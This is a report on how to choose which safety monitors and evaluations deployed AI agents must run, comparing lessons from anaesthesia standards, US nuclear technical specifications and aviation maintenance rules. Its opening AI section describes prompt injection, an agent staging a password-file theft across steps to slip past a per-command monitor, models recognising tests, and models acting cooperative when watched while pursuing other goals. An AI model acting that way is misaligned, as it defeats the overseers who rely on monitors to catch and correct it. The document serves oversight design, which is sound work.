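# Choosing which safety monitors and evaluations deployed AI systems must run continuously

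## What is a required monitor or evaluation, and what does "continuous" mean?

An AI system's operator, the company or agency that runs it, can check the system with monitors and evaluations while people are using it. Monitors are automated or human checks on the system's real inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions. Evaluations give the system chosen tasks to measure what it can do or tends to do. A check is required when a law, a regulator or another binding rule obliges the operator to run it. Nuclear regulators, aviation authorities and medical societies have kept lists of required checks for decades. Work on such lists for AI systems is recent, and it is harder than necessary because people use "monitoring" and "continuous" to mean different things.

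A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs on a customer's behalf. When a customer reports a bug, an agent with internet access might read forty files, search the web, install a package from a public repository, run the tests and push its fix to a shared codebase, without a person approving the individual steps. The agent's operator can choose from at least seven kinds of check.

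### What each check picks up and what it misses

Input and output classifiers are the monitors closest to the user. A small model reads each request before the agent acts on it and each reply before the customer gets it, and labels the text acceptable or not. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes guard models such as Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, which label text "safe" or "unsafe" under a written policy. They are well suited to catching outright requests for malware, but they can miss harms that fit none of the policy's categories. The guards in the benchmark's experiments had no category for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file and the agent follows them as if its user had typed them. This is a serious gap for an agent that browses the internet, though the experiments predate newer guards built for agents.

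Action monitors check the commands an agent runs, the files it opens and the addresses it contacts. They can detect harm that the conversation doesn't reveal, such as a command that deletes a database. In a standard agent, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a wrong or missing tool call (a request by the model to run an outside program) becomes visible only after execution, through logs or checks on the output. The paper proposes using probes to read the model's internal activations before it acts. These probes are small classifiers that estimate whether a step needs a tool and how risky the step is. The software then allows the action, blocks it or sends it for review.

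A monitor's memory also matters, because an action monitor that judges each command in isolation may pass an agent that copies a password file, compresses it ten minutes later and then uploads the archive. But giving the monitor more to read doesn't reliably fix this. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* adapted work by Arike and colleagues, who found that monitors often do better when shown less.

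The fullest source on the limits of the other checks is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4). It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025. The workshops had 33, 26 and 157 attendees, which adds up to 216, though the report gives a total of "over 250". Most of the workshop evidence consists of anonymous, near-verbatim remarks from notes, so the report is a good guide to what practitioners found difficult but not to how common any difficulty is. Its literature review stops at June 2025.

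Reasoning monitors read the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. They can detect a bad plan before the model issues a command, but they miss whatever the model does not write down. Rao and colleagues quote Baker and colleagues, who saw "promising early signs" in the method but wanted more research on how to build and use such monitors. They also quote Balesni and colleagues, who describe models that might present themselves as cooperative while being watched and pursue other goals when they are unlikely to be caught.

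In log review, a person or another model reads the stored record afterwards. The reviewer can follow a task from start to finish and notice patterns across many customers, but by then the agent has already acted. The record may also be incomplete. A coding agent leaves traces with the model's provider, on the customer's machines and at the websites it visits, and workshop attendees complained about logging across this kind of distributed infrastructure. Privacy law can stop companies from sharing logs that contain personal data. Anthropic's Clio, a tool that summarises usage in aggregate, eases the privacy problem, but Anthropic concedes that it cannot definitively establish what a user intended.

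Drift tracking compares recent traffic with an earlier baseline, such as the share of tasks that end in an error or the mix of jobs that customers bring. It works for slow changes that no single transcript would reveal, but not for finding one disastrous command among a million ordinary ones. It also requires labels that show which outputs were correct. Dolin and colleagues, another of NIST's sources, point out that these labels often arrive late, cost a lot or never come. Without them, an operator may know that the traffic has changed but not whether the agent has got worse.

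Repeated capability tests are evaluations. The operator might give the agent the same hacking tasks after each update to learn whether the new version can complete any that the old one could not. This can uncover an ability that no customer has used yet, which no monitor on real traffic can do. However, it doesn't show what customers do with the agent.

Incident reports come from people, such as a customer whose files vanished or the owner of a website that the agent attacked. These reports can reveal harm that every automated check missed, including harm outside the operator's systems. But they depend on someone noticing the harm and having a reason to report it, and the NIST attendees saw few incentives to report and a tendency for reports to follow whatever reaches the news. Paeth and colleagues raise a harder case, in which the harm is spread across thousands of people and may be too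 small for any one of them to notice.

### Why a test before release is not enough

Operators have reason to run monitors and evaluations even if the developer tested the model thoroughly before release. One reason is that an agent can act differently each time it gets the same instruction, so tests only sample its behaviour. Suppose the coding agent does something destructive in one task out of 10,000. A developer who runs 1,000 test tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. In a million tasks after release, the agent would do something destructive about 100 times.

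Customers also find uses for the agent that nobody tested, and the web pages and software packages it relies on change daily, even when nobody touches the model. Naihin and colleagues, whom Rao and colleagues cite, note that both an agent and its surroundings can change. Attendees said they struggled to keep pace with vendors' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor a new feature before they switched it on. If an operator rents its model from a developer, last month's test results may describe a model it no longer runs.

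The most awkward reason is that some models can recognise a test. Rao and colleagues report cases of this and take them as a reason to suspect that the models behave differently in use, though they do not claim to have shown it. If they are right, an evaluation repeated every month has the same flaw each time. Monitors on real work are less exposed to this problem, because an agent that behaves well when a monitor reads every command is at least behaving well on real tasks. That protection weakens when the monitor reads only some commands and the agent can tell which. Yampolskiy, also among NIST's sources, warns that a system aware of a monitor could mislead even that monitor about its intentions.

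### Four decisions about every check

A rule whose full text is "the operator shall monitor the agent's actions" makes a check compulsory but doesn't specify how often the check runs, how much of the agent's activity it covers, or what must happen when it raises an alarm or breaks down. An operator could comply by having someone read a hundred transcripts every quarter.

Frequency is how often a monitor runs, and coverage is the share of a system's activity that it examines. A classifier can run constantly but examine only one command in fifty, while a nightly review can examine every command from that day. If the agent leaks a customer's credentials in a single command, the classifier has a 2% chance of examining that command, though it would do so at once. The review will certainly examine it, but perhaps twenty hours after the leak. Which is better depends on how fast the harm spreads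 and whether anyone can undo it, but a rule that specifies only "continuous monitoring" would favor the classifier regardless of either.

One attendee at the NIST workshops found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The response could be to block the command, pause the agent, call an engineer or just log the anomaly. Calling an engineer is workable for ten alarms a day but not ten thousand, and Yampolskiy doubts that people can keep up with live monitoring at scale.

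Operators need a separate instruction for when the monitor itself breaks down. They can easily miss a breakdown, because a crashed classifier raises no alerts, and neither does a working one that has found nothing. Either the agent stops until the monitor is back, or it continues under a compensating measure, a substitute safeguard that must be in place while a required check is not running. For the coding agent, a person could approve each command that reaches outside the customer's own machines.

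### What NIST left open

Rao and colleagues sorted what they heard and read into six categories of monitoring. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether its infrastructure provides steady service. Human factors monitoring covers the quality and transparency of the system's interactions with people. Security monitoring checks for exposure to attack and misuse, and compliance monitoring checks for departures from laws, standards and policies. The sixth category, large-scale impacts, covers broad downstream effects, including whether the system promotes "human flourishing".

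These categories sort checks by purpose, not mechanism, so a single log of the coding agent's commands could serve functionality, security and compliance. NIST's definition of monitoring is also broad. It covers any type of measurement after deployment, including evaluations, and the measurement need only be "potentially" continuous. An operator could therefore meet the definition by rerunning a benchmark twice a year, without ever looking at a real task. That breadth is fine for a survey of the field, but a legal duty defined this way would leave the operator to decide what it required.

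The workshops and papers produced no agreed answers about scope. They left open whether monitoring should depend on the level of risk or on the particular use, whether existing metrics suffice, and when an AI feature inside an ordinary commercial product is too marginal to need monitoring. Attendees also asked how often monitoring should happen and whether time or events should set the schedule. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Berglund, one of the authors under review, adds the question of when re-evaluation may stop, perhaps when the operator withdraws the model or when more powerful ones are in use. NIST's *New Report*, the web page that announced the study in March 2026, presents the right cadence as an open question and invites comments.

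### Continuous, continual, periodic, event-triggered

Anaesthetists met the same problem decades ago and dealt with it in a footnote. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Standards for Basic Anesthetic Monitoring* (1986), in the text that the society reaffirmed in December 2020, define "continual" as "repeated regularly and frequently in steady rapid succession" and "continuous" as "prolonged without any interruption at any time". A hospital policy, *Intra-Anesthesia Care* (2025), cites a further amendment of 15 October 2025, a date that rests on that policy alone, and gives the same two definitions. (Deaths under anaesthesia fell sharply as monitoring improved, though *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* records a dispute over the cause.)

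The society then sets the timing for each check separately. It marks with an asterisk the checks that the responsible anaesthesiologist may waive in extenuating circumstances, preferably noting the reasons in the patient's record.

| Check | Timing | Marked as waivable |
|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiogram | Continuously displayed, from the start of anaesthesia until preparations to leave the room | Yes |
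| Alarm for a disconnected ventilator | In continuous use whenever a ventilator controls breathing | No |
| Exhaled carbon dioxide, with a breathing tube or laryngeal mask in place | Continual, until removal or the start of transfer | Yes |
| Blood pressure and heart rate | At least every five minutes | Yes |
| Body temperature | When staff intend, anticipate or suspect a significant change | No |

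Three of these timings apply directly to AI systems. A continuous check runs without interruption whenever the system runs, as the ventilator alarm does. A periodic check repeats at a set interval, as blood pressure readings do, whether the interval is five minutes or six months. An event-triggered check runs when a specified event occurs, such as an expected change in a patient's temperature or, for the coding agent, a model update or an incident. A "continual" check is a periodic check frequent enough that it can be mistaken for a continuous one. The society accepts that brief interruptions of continual monitoring may be unavoidable.

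Even anaesthetists sometimes use "continuous" and "continual" interchangeably. OpenAnesthesia's *ASA Standards for Basic Anesthetic Monitoring*, an online summary, calls for "continuous monitoring" of oxygenation, ventilation, circulation and temperature where the society wrote "continually evaluated". The hospital policy reproduces both definitions but then gives exhaled carbon dioxide as an example of continuous monitoring. The confusion may matter little in an operating theatre, where a qualified person must be in the room throughout, but with an agent that can run dozens of commands in a minute, it would matter whether a monitor checks each command or checks only once a minute.

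For software that works in steps, "without interruption" has to mean at every step. An action monitor that examines each command before it runs is continuous, even if the agent sits idle all night. But continuous monitoring doesn't guarantee a prompt response. A coding agent's classifier could flag every suspicious command within a second and send the flags to a queue that someone doesn't check until Monday. The anaesthetists' standards address this problem by requiring alarms that staff can hear. The pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, must also sound a tone that varies in pitch, so that staff notice if it stops.

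*Adequate interval for the monitoring of vital signs during endotracheal intubation* argues that the conventional fixed interval of five minutes can suit a stable patient but be too long for an unstable one. It favours changing the interval while a doctor inserts the breathing tube, when vital signs can shift abruptly. It also notes that short intervals take up a good deal of the anaesthetist's time and effort.

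## How did nuclear regulation decide which checks are compulsory?

Unlike the anaesthetists' short list of required checks, the lists of compulsory limits and tests for US nuclear plants grew so long that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came to believe their length was making plants less safe. The NRC then took 13 years to turn a proposal for shortening them into law.

### How the lists grew

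The lists, called technical specifications, are part of a plant's licence, and the operator cannot change them without the NRC's approval. The most relevant entries here are limiting conditions for operation and surveillance requirements. A limiting condition for operation is the lowest level of equipment function or performance at which the plant may keep running normally. A surveillance requirement is a compulsory test, calibration or inspection to show that the plant meets a limiting condition.

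*Affected Technical Specification Pages* (1994), a filing from the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, contains typical rules for the diesel generators that power safety equipment when the outside electricity supply fails. If two required generators are out of order, staff must check the plant's connections to the grid within an hour and then at least every eight hours. They have two hours to get one generator working again. If they can't, they must bring the reactor to hot standby within the next six hours and to cold shutdown within 30 hours after that. Because these deadlines are set in advance, staff don't have to decide during a breakdown how long the plant may keep running.

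These lists stem from a 1968 rule that required each operator to derive its technical specifications from its safety analysis report, the document that works through what could go wrong at the plant. The regulator could add anything it found appropriate, and the rule gave no clear criteria for leaving things out. According to the NRC's account in the Federal Register (1995), the specifications grew to include "essentially all other Commission requirements" for running a reactor. Operators needed a licence amendment to change any entry, and applications for amendments rose several-fold. The NRC concluded that this diverted its staff and the operators from more important requirements, with an "adverse but unquantifiable" effect on safety.

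In March 1982 the NRC proposed keeping some of the specifications in the licence and moving the rest into a second group, called "supplemental specifications". Operators could change most of these within set conditions without asking the NRC first. The agency deferred the proposal because it had trouble defining which requirements belonged in which group and had more urgent licensing work.

The NRC set up a task group in 1983 to study the compulsory tests. Two reports followed in the autumn of 1985, one from the agency's staff and one from an industry body, the Atomic Industrial Forum. Both proposed criteria for what the specifications should cover. In February 1987 the NRC published three criteria as interim policy. It also listed systems that operators should keep in the specifications because experience and risk calculations had shown that they mattered. A fourth criterion replaced that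 list in July 1993. All four became law in August 1995, and their wording was unchanged in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* on 9 July 2026. The result looks much like the 1982 proposal, with the addition of the dividing line that the proposal lacked.

### What the four criteria cover

A plant needs a limiting condition for anything that meets any of the criteria. The NRC explained the criteria in its 1993 policy statement. Grimes (1994), the head of an NRC division, enclosed the statement in a reply to a member of the public.

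Criterion 1 covers installed instruments that detect serious deterioration of the reactor coolant pressure boundary (the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water) and display it in the control room. Leak detectors, for example, give operators a chance to fix a leak or shut down before a pipe breaks. The NRC excluded instruments that detect the precursors of a leak or help to locate one, such as loose-parts monitors and earthquake sensors.

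Criterion 2 covers the starting conditions that an accident analysis assumes. For example, an analysis might show that the reactor would survive a burst pipe if its pressure and temperature were within a certain range when the pipe burst. A plant running outside that range could have an accident that nobody has analysed, so the range becomes a limiting condition. The criterion applies only to accidents that breach or threaten one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material. It includes some properties that operators can't read directly from an instrument, such as how strongly the nuclear reaction responds to a change in water temperature.

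Criterion 3 covers the equipment that the analysis relies on to limit the damage, which the NRC calls the "primary success path". An emergency cooling pump would qualify, and so would the diesel generator that powers it. Backups generally don't qualify, and the NRC gives the example of safety valves that only back up other valves during a cold shutdown. The success path must already allow for the failure of a single component, which reduces the risk of leaving backups out.

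Criterion 4 covers anything that operating experience or a probabilistic risk assessment has shown to be important to public safety. A probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core or release radioactive material. The NRC named four systems that qualified, including standby liquid control, which can stop the nuclear reaction with a neutron-absorbing solution if the control rods fail. The other criteria depend on accidents that designers chose in advance to analyse, so Criterion 4 can cover equipment whose importance that analysis missed.

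A risk calculation can add an item to the list but cannot remove one by itself. Some commenters on the 1987 policy thought calculations should also be able to remove low-risk items, but the NRC disagreed. If a calculation suggests that an item meeting one of the first three criteria could be dropped, NRC staff must also review the question by conventional engineering methods. This probably leaves a few low-risk items on the list, but it guards against the worst mistake in a risk calculation, which is omitting a type of accident altogether.

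An item goes on the list because of its role in the argument that the plant is safe. None of the criteria is based on cost or on how easy the item is to test.

### Why tests have no criteria of their own

The NRC applied the criteria to limiting conditions, not to tests. In 1995, one commenter wanted it to apply them to tests as well, so that operators could move less important tests out of the licence. The NRC replied that if a limiting condition stays in the specifications, so do all its tests and its instructions for what to do when something fails. If a limiting condition leaves the specifications, its tests leave too.

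Each compulsory monitor comes with a compulsory test, because a plant that can't safely run without a working leak detector needs some way of knowing that the detector works. This pairing saves the regulator from judging the importance of every calibration and inspection separately. AI operators could use the same pairing to catch classifiers that have crashed. But it doesn't determine how thorough a test should be or how often staff should run it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission went on correcting those choices for decades.

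### Where the other requirements went

Operators of existing plants could keep their old specifications. Those that adopted the criteria could move the remaining requirements into documents they controlled themselves, such as the final safety analysis report, the quality assurance plan or the security plan. They needed a licence amendment to do this, and the NRC expected them to state where each requirement would go and what would control it there.

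A requirement in the safety analysis report still binds the operator, but the operator now makes the first decision about changing it. Section 50.59 of the regulations lets an operator change the plant or its procedures without the NRC's approval unless the change meets certain criteria. In 1993, one criterion was that the change raised an "unreviewed safety question". NRC inspectors check how well operators make this judgement. Some requirements didn't fit any of the usual documents, and NRC staff decided case by case whether to require another enforceable control for them.

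### Were the objections fair?

The NRC received only three letters about the proposed rule, but they contained serious objections, and some of them pulled in opposite directions.

A commenter for the nuclear industry complained that Criterion 4 was too vague and wanted the NRC to wait until both sides agreed on what it meant. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had already asked for a better definition of "significant to public health and safety". The NRC answered that an item would qualify only if it was necessary for adequate protection of the public or provided substantial additional protection. It promised more guidance and argued that, in the meantime, its backfit rule, which restricts new demands on existing plants, would keep its staff from overusing the criterion.

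This answers the fear of overreach reasonably well, but it answers the charge of vagueness poorly. "Substantial" is hardly more precise than "significant", and the NRC admitted that it expected to refine such phrases with experience. Still, the 1982 proposal had already stalled because the dividing line was hard to define, and a second long wait would have left the overlong lists in place. The NRC had a better argument when a commenter asked it to delete operating experience from the criterion as too subjective. It replied that some risk models aren't sophisticated enough to capture everything that operators have learned.

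The other main critic thought the rule would remove too much. This commenter argued that if requirements left the licence, the NRC would find them harder to enforce and operators would give them less attention. The NRC replied that shorter specifications would focus attention on the conditions that mattered most, and that it could still inspect plants and penalise violations. Its own wording undercuts the second claim. In the Federal Register it "requires compliance" with technical specifications but only "expects adherence" to commitments in documents that operators control. In its 1993 policy statement, the NRC had also conceded that some of the requirements' new locations lacked the "direct enforceability" of technical specifications. The critic was right that some enforceability was lost, though far from all of it, because operators must still obey section 50.59.

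The NRC gave its weakest answer to the same critic's objection that the public would lose influence. People can take part in the review of a licence amendment, so fewer amendments would mean fewer chances to do so. The NRC listed fewer amendment requests among the aims of the reform. The agency pointed out that each operator would need an amendment to move its requirements, but that gives the public only one opportunity, before any later changes they might want to contest. When a member of the public raised the problem in 1994, Grimes answered that established processes would identify the changes that needed the NRC's approval. He didn't claim that the public would have a say in the others.

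The last objection concerned the "unquantifiable" harm that had justified the reform. The critic found it curious that an industry and an agency that claimed to quantify the risks of nuclear power couldn't quantify this harm, and added: "Perhaps if it is unquantifiable, the alleged adverse impact does not really exist." The NRC replied that every regulatory approach involves uncertainty and that this wouldn't stop it from making improvements.

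The critic's conclusion doesn't follow, because many real harms are hard to measure. But the NRC's reply gave no example of an operator overlooking something important because the list was too long. The NRC cited the size of the specifications and the number of amendments, which show that the lists were burdensome but not that they were dangerous. It had better evidence that some of the listed tests were causing damage.

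### How testing can do harm

Tests can make equipment less reliable because they cause wear, give staff chances to make mistakes and reduce redundancy while part of a system is under test. According to the NRC (1989), operators had to review how often they tested the systems that shut down the reactor, taking these effects into account.

In December 1992 NRC staff published NUREG-1366, a review of the tests in technical specifications. In the extracts attached to the Comanche Peak filing, the staff describe pumps that push water through a narrower pipe during tests than in an emergency, which makes them run inefficiently and degrades them. Electronic equipment wears or breaks when technicians unplug it. Operators also have to reduce power before some valve tests to avoid an upset that would trip the reactor (shut it down automatically). The Idaho National Laboratory (INL) found that the "overwhelming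 majority" of trips involving reactor protection systems occurred during maintenance or testing, though that finding doesn't separate the two.

The best-documented case is the diesel generators. A plant may need them to start within ten seconds in an emergency and take on their load soon afterwards, so operators tested them under similar conditions. NUREG-1366 warned that going from zero to full load in two minutes or less can wear piston rings and cylinder liners up to 40 times faster than normal. Manufacturers may recommend taking 30 minutes or more. A study for the Electric Power Research Institute found 585 failures among 136 generators between January 1979 and early 1983, and linked only 70 of them (12%) to tests. The data predate a 1984 letter in which the NRC urged operators to make fewer sudden starts from cold.

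A requirement for "alternate testing" made matters worse at some plants. When one piece of safety equipment failed, staff had to keep testing other equipment, some of it apparently unrelated, until they had repaired the first. The owner of the Vermont Yankee plant calculated that, compared with monthly tests, these daily tests made its core spray system, which cools the reactor in an emergency, unavailable at least four times as much, and its diesel generators about three times as much. The owner wanted to change the requirement, and the NRC was still reviewing the owner's analysis. But the 1983 task group had reached similar conclusions, and NUREG-1366 recommended that all plants delete the requirement.

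The staff wanted to keep some demanding or frequent tests. They wanted rapid loading to stay in the tests at each refuelling that simulate a loss of outside power, since a generator that loads only gently in tests may not cope in an emergency. They also left weekly battery checks alone, although an industry standard called for some of them only monthly or quarterly. Human error, including during tests, accounted for 52 of 248 reported battery failures, but low specific gravity in the battery fluid, which the weekly checks measure, accounted for 67.

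The NRC's *Line-Item Technical Specifications Improvements to Reduce Surveillance Requirements* (1993), a letter to operators, found that most tests during power operation were important and that only "a small fraction" of the test intervals warranted relaxation. Testing did cause harm, but that justified changing only particular tests.

### Compulsory tests with adjustable intervals

The NRC later found a way to keep a test compulsory without fixing its interval in the licence. Under the Surveillance Frequency Control Program, the test stays in the technical specifications, but most time-based intervals move to a list that the operator maintains. Limerick, a plant in Pennsylvania, received the first approval in 2006. The NRC's *Notice of Availability of Technical Specification Improvement To Relocate Surveillance Frequencies* (2009) then offered a standard version to other plants.

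To change these intervals, operators must follow the *Risk-Informed Method for Control of Surveillance Frequencies* (2007), written by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, and approved by the NRC. The technical specifications cite the method, which makes it legally binding.

An operator first chooses a test interval to change. It may want to test less often because of cost, wear on the equipment or the chance of a mistake during the test, while repeated failures may lead it to test more often. It then checks whether it has promised the NRC to keep the existing interval. Next it estimates how much the change would add to the plant's risk, since a longer interval gives a failure more time to go unnoticed. A panel of plant staff from several disciplines considers this estimate alongside the equipment's test history, the manufacturer's recommendations and other evidence, and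 can reject the change. Afterwards the operator must track how the equipment performs. Before it can lengthen the same interval again, it needs three successful tests in a row, or two if the interval is longer than six months.

The method also sets numerical limits. A single change must add less than one in a million per year to the core damage frequency, the estimated yearly rate of accidents that damage the reactor core. All changes together must add less than one in 100,000, and the plant's total must stay below one in 10,000. The limits for large early releases of radioactive material are one-tenth as high.

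These calculations are cautious in that operators can count only the added risk of testing less often, without putting a number on benefits such as reduced wear. However, the method assumes, less cautiously, that equipment will fail at the same rate when staff test it less often, and it relies on later monitoring to confirm this.

Four kinds of interval stay out of the operator's hands:

- intervals that another approved programme sets, such as the one for containment leak tests
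- tests that follow an event, such as each full withdrawal of a control rod
- one-off tests with a deadline after an event, such as within 24 hours of the reactor reaching 95% power
- intervals that depend on a specific condition, such as the age or deterioration of a battery.

Industry groups disputed the last of these. They wanted control over the shorter intervals for old and worn batteries, but the NRC held that such conditions fell outside the approved method. That seems right, because the method assumes a steady failure rate and so is poorly suited to a battery that has begun to deteriorate.

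The NRC's slides *Risk Management Technical Specifications Initiative 5b, Surveillance Frequency Control Program* (2011) report that the programme attracted many applications, and list longer equipment life and better safety among its benefits. But Callaway, a plant in Missouri that received approval in July 2011, had lengthened only two intervals by December 2017, one for a weekly battery inspection and one for a test of devices that trigger a trip. *Surveillance Frequency Control Program Implementing Insights* (Li and Billings, 2018) describes mainly organisational obstacles. Callaway's risk analysts had been running the whole programme as well as doing the calculations, and other operators reported too few staff or a poor understanding of the procedure.

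Callaway's third proposed change was a longer interval for a large test of the system that starts emergency equipment automatically. In a 2012 draft, this raised the calculated core damage frequency by 7.50E-07 per year, or one additional accident in about 1.3 million years. Engineers then split the test into smaller ones so that the change would leave several functions unaffected. A preliminary 2018 estimate of the increase was 4.11E-07 per year, or one additional accident in about 2.4 million years. The calculated increase in large early releases fell by 96%.

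Both core damage figures were already below the limit for a single change. The engineers wanted to save room under the cumulative limit for all changes so that they could lengthen more intervals later. Li and Billings, who work for nuclear operators, credit the split with the improvement. But six years separate the draft from the preliminary estimate, and other parts of the analysis may have changed too. Callaway's experience does show that a cumulative limit can give operators a reason to make each change as small as possible. Two completed changes at one plant are too few to show whether the programme improved safety.

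### A different dividing line for newer plants

Part 53 of the regulations, a newer alternative route to a licence, doesn't use the four criteria. As of 17 July 2026, *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components* (section 53.710 of the Code of Federal Regulations) requires a plant to have limiting conditions and surveillance requirements for each item it classifies as safety-related. Part 53 defines both terms much as the older rules do, and an operator that fails to meet a limiting condition must still shut down or take a permitted remedial action.

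A second group of equipment is safety-significant but not safety-related. This part of the technical specifications does not cover it, and the operator must control it by other means, including rules about who may alter it and who must approve the alteration. The arrangement resembles the two tiers of 1982. At an older plant, Criterion 4 would give a limiting condition to equipment that only a risk assessment shows to be important, but under Part 53 some of that equipment could fall into the second group instead.

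Part 53 is simpler to apply, because the operator has to classify its equipment anyway. But if the operator wrongly decides that a pump isn't safety-related, the pump loses both its limiting condition and its compulsory tests, and Part 53 has no separate criterion based on operating experience that would restore them.

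## How do aviation and air-pollution rules choose what must be monitored?

The US nuclear criteria depend mostly on accidents that designers have already analysed. Aviation engineers start with a single part of an aircraft and work out what would happen if it failed, especially if nobody noticed. US air-pollution regulators look for factory equipment that would pollute heavily if its filters or scrubbers stopped working, and they don't need to know how that failure would happen.

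### Why airlines gave up most overhauls

Airline mechanics used to remove and rebuild many parts at a fixed age, whether or not anything was wrong with them. According to *MSG-3, The Intelligent Maintenance*, a trade-press article from AviationPros, airlines found that many parts didn't become more likely to fail as they aged. Overhauls made equipment less reliable, because newly installed parts often fail early. Nuclear regulators had a similar experience with diesel generators.

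In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), a report for the US Department of Defense, United Airlines managers Nowlan and Heap argued instead that every scheduled task needs an explicit reason, based on the consequences of the failure it addresses. Simple parts, which have only one or a few ways of failing, often become less reliable with age, but complex parts usually don't unless one way of failing dominates. An age limit therefore does little to make most complex parts more reliable. According to AviationPros, the report concluded that about 89% of items gain no reliability from an age limit.

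The Douglas DC-8 entered service with 339 items due for scheduled overhaul, while the larger and more complex DC-10 had seven, none of them engines, according to *The Savvy Aviator #47*, an AVweb column for pilots. The column credits reliability-centred maintenance, but the DC-10 entered service in 1971, so its programme must have come from an earlier version of the method. The comparison measures how much work was saved, not the effect on safety.

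Nowlan and Heap recognised only four kinds of scheduled task. Three help prevent a part from failing. Mechanics can inspect it for signs that it is about to fail, overhaul it before a set age, or discard it before a set age. The fourth, "failure-finding", checks for hidden failures, which have already happened without the crew noticing. It comes too late to save the part, but it lets mechanics repair the part before a second failure combines with the first to cause an accident.

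### How MSG-3 selects a task

Airlines and manufacturers now use a decision method called MSG-3, named after the Maintenance Steering Group. Analysts using its predecessor, MSG-2, started with proposed maintenance tasks and evaluated each one. Nowlan and Heap started with the consequences of failure instead, and MSG-3 analysts likewise classify failures by their effects before choosing tasks.

Bentley (2026), writing for an aviation training company, explains that the analysis depends on whether the crew will notice the failure. If they will, analysts ask whether it affects safety and, if not, whether it would disrupt flights or only cost money to repair. If they won't, analysts ask whether the failure would endanger the aircraft when combined with one further failure. The answers place the failure in one of five categories, which the *RAM Commander User Manual*, a guide to reliability software,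 numbers from 5 to 9.

| Category | Would the crew notice? | What the failure affects | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | Safety | A task that makes the risk acceptable, or a redesign |
| 6 | Yes | Flight operations | A task only if it is worth its cost |
| 7 | Yes | Costs alone | A task only if it is worth its cost |
| 8 | No | Safety, if one more failure occurs | A task that makes the risk acceptable, or a redesign |
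| 9 | No | Costs alone | A task only if it is worth its cost |

The last column largely follows Nowlan and Heap's principles. If a failure threatens safety and no maintenance task can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, the manufacturer has to redesign the part. If a failure would only cost money, analysts can leave the part alone until it breaks. Nowlan and Heap were stricter than the column about hidden failures. They wanted scheduled maintenance for all of them, because otherwise nobody would notice the fault and report it.

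Suppose the only smoke detector in an aircraft's cargo hold stops responding to smoke. The crew wouldn't notice, because a working detector is also silent when there is no smoke. Analysts then consider what would happen if a second failure, a wiring fault, set fire to the cargo. The crew might not learn of the fire until it was out of control, so the detector's failure belongs in category 8.

Analysts then go through the possible tasks. Inspecting the detector for early signs of failure helps only if it deteriorates in a way mechanics can see or measure. Replacing it at a fixed age helps only if older detectors fail more often. If neither is true, mechanics have to test the detector with artificial smoke at regular intervals. If testing doesn't reduce the risk enough, the manufacturer has to change the design, perhaps by adding a second detector.

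The manufacturer could also add a self-test that lights a warning lamp in the cockpit. The crew would then notice the failure, and analysts would have to reclassify it as evident. The answers in MSG-3 therefore depend on the aircraft's design as well as the danger.

### When an aviation check becomes compulsory

Airlines and manufacturers help manage MSG-3 tasks and can lengthen some intervals as they gain experience. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controls certification maintenance requirements more tightly. These are scheduled tasks that become a limitation of the type certificate, the FAA's approval of an aircraft's design.

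The FAA's *Certification Maintenance Requirements* (2011) sets out how to select required maintenance tasks. In a safety assessment, the manufacturer examines how likely each dangerous combination of failures is. It then lists candidate tasks that would reveal a hidden failure in one of these combinations, or wear that is about to cause a failure. A committee of manufacturer, airline and FAA staff reviews the candidates, and the FAA makes the final decision.

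A candidate maintenance task should become a certification maintenance requirement if two failures, one of them hidden, could cause a catastrophe, which usually means several deaths and the loss of the aircraft. For a less severe combination, an MSG-3 task in category 8 can be enough. Its interval must be shorter than the interval the certification analysis requires, and the manufacturer needs a way to prevent later extensions beyond that limit. Some manufacturers have used half the required interval as a margin.

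MSG-3 doesn't cover combinations of three or more failures, so it can't supply substitutes for the candidate tasks that address them. The FAA's draft revision of its guidance, also called *Certification Maintenance Requirements*, would therefore make those tasks certification maintenance requirements.

The FAA's limits determine how often mechanics must test the smoke detector. Suppose that in each hour of flight, the detector has a one in a million chance of failing and a wiring fault has a one in 10 million chance of starting a fire. The FAA wants the probability of a catastrophe to be about one in a billion per hour or less. If mechanics tested the detector every 20,000 hours, it would be broken about 1% of the time on average. The chance of a fire while the detector was broken would then be about one in a billion per hour, which just meets the target.

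But an aircraft can meet a limit on average risk and still spend long periods one failure away from disaster. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in effect since September of that year, therefore adds limits for catastrophes that need only two failures. One is that the probability of the hidden failure can't exceed one in 1,000. If that means the chance of the detector failing before its next test, mechanics must test it every 1,000 hours, 20 times as often as the average would require. The manufacturer must also show that further protection against failures is impractical, and that a catastrophe would still be unlikely if the detector had already failed.

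The FAA originally proposed applying the one-in-1,000 limit to every hidden failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome, unless the manufacturer proved that meeting the limit was impractical. The avionics maker Garmin objected that this would cover even a failure that mattered only in combination with several others. The FAA moved the broader limit into its guidance, as one way to comply. The compromise seems sensible because it reserves the strictest requirement for aircraft that are one failure from catastrophe. Manufacturers must still eliminate other hidden failures where practical, or else minimise how long they last, unless the aircraft would meet the main safety targets with the failure already present.

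Manufacturers had long set up these inspections as industry practice, but no regulation required them to until the 2024 rule. They must now establish certification maintenance requirements "as necessary", a phrase the FAA added after Brazil's aviation authority questioned whether every failure condition needed one. The FAA expected little extra cost, because US manufacturers already had to meet similar European rules. For the same reason, it will be hard to tell whether making the checks compulsory prevented any accidents.

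### Why a clean record isn't enough to drop a check

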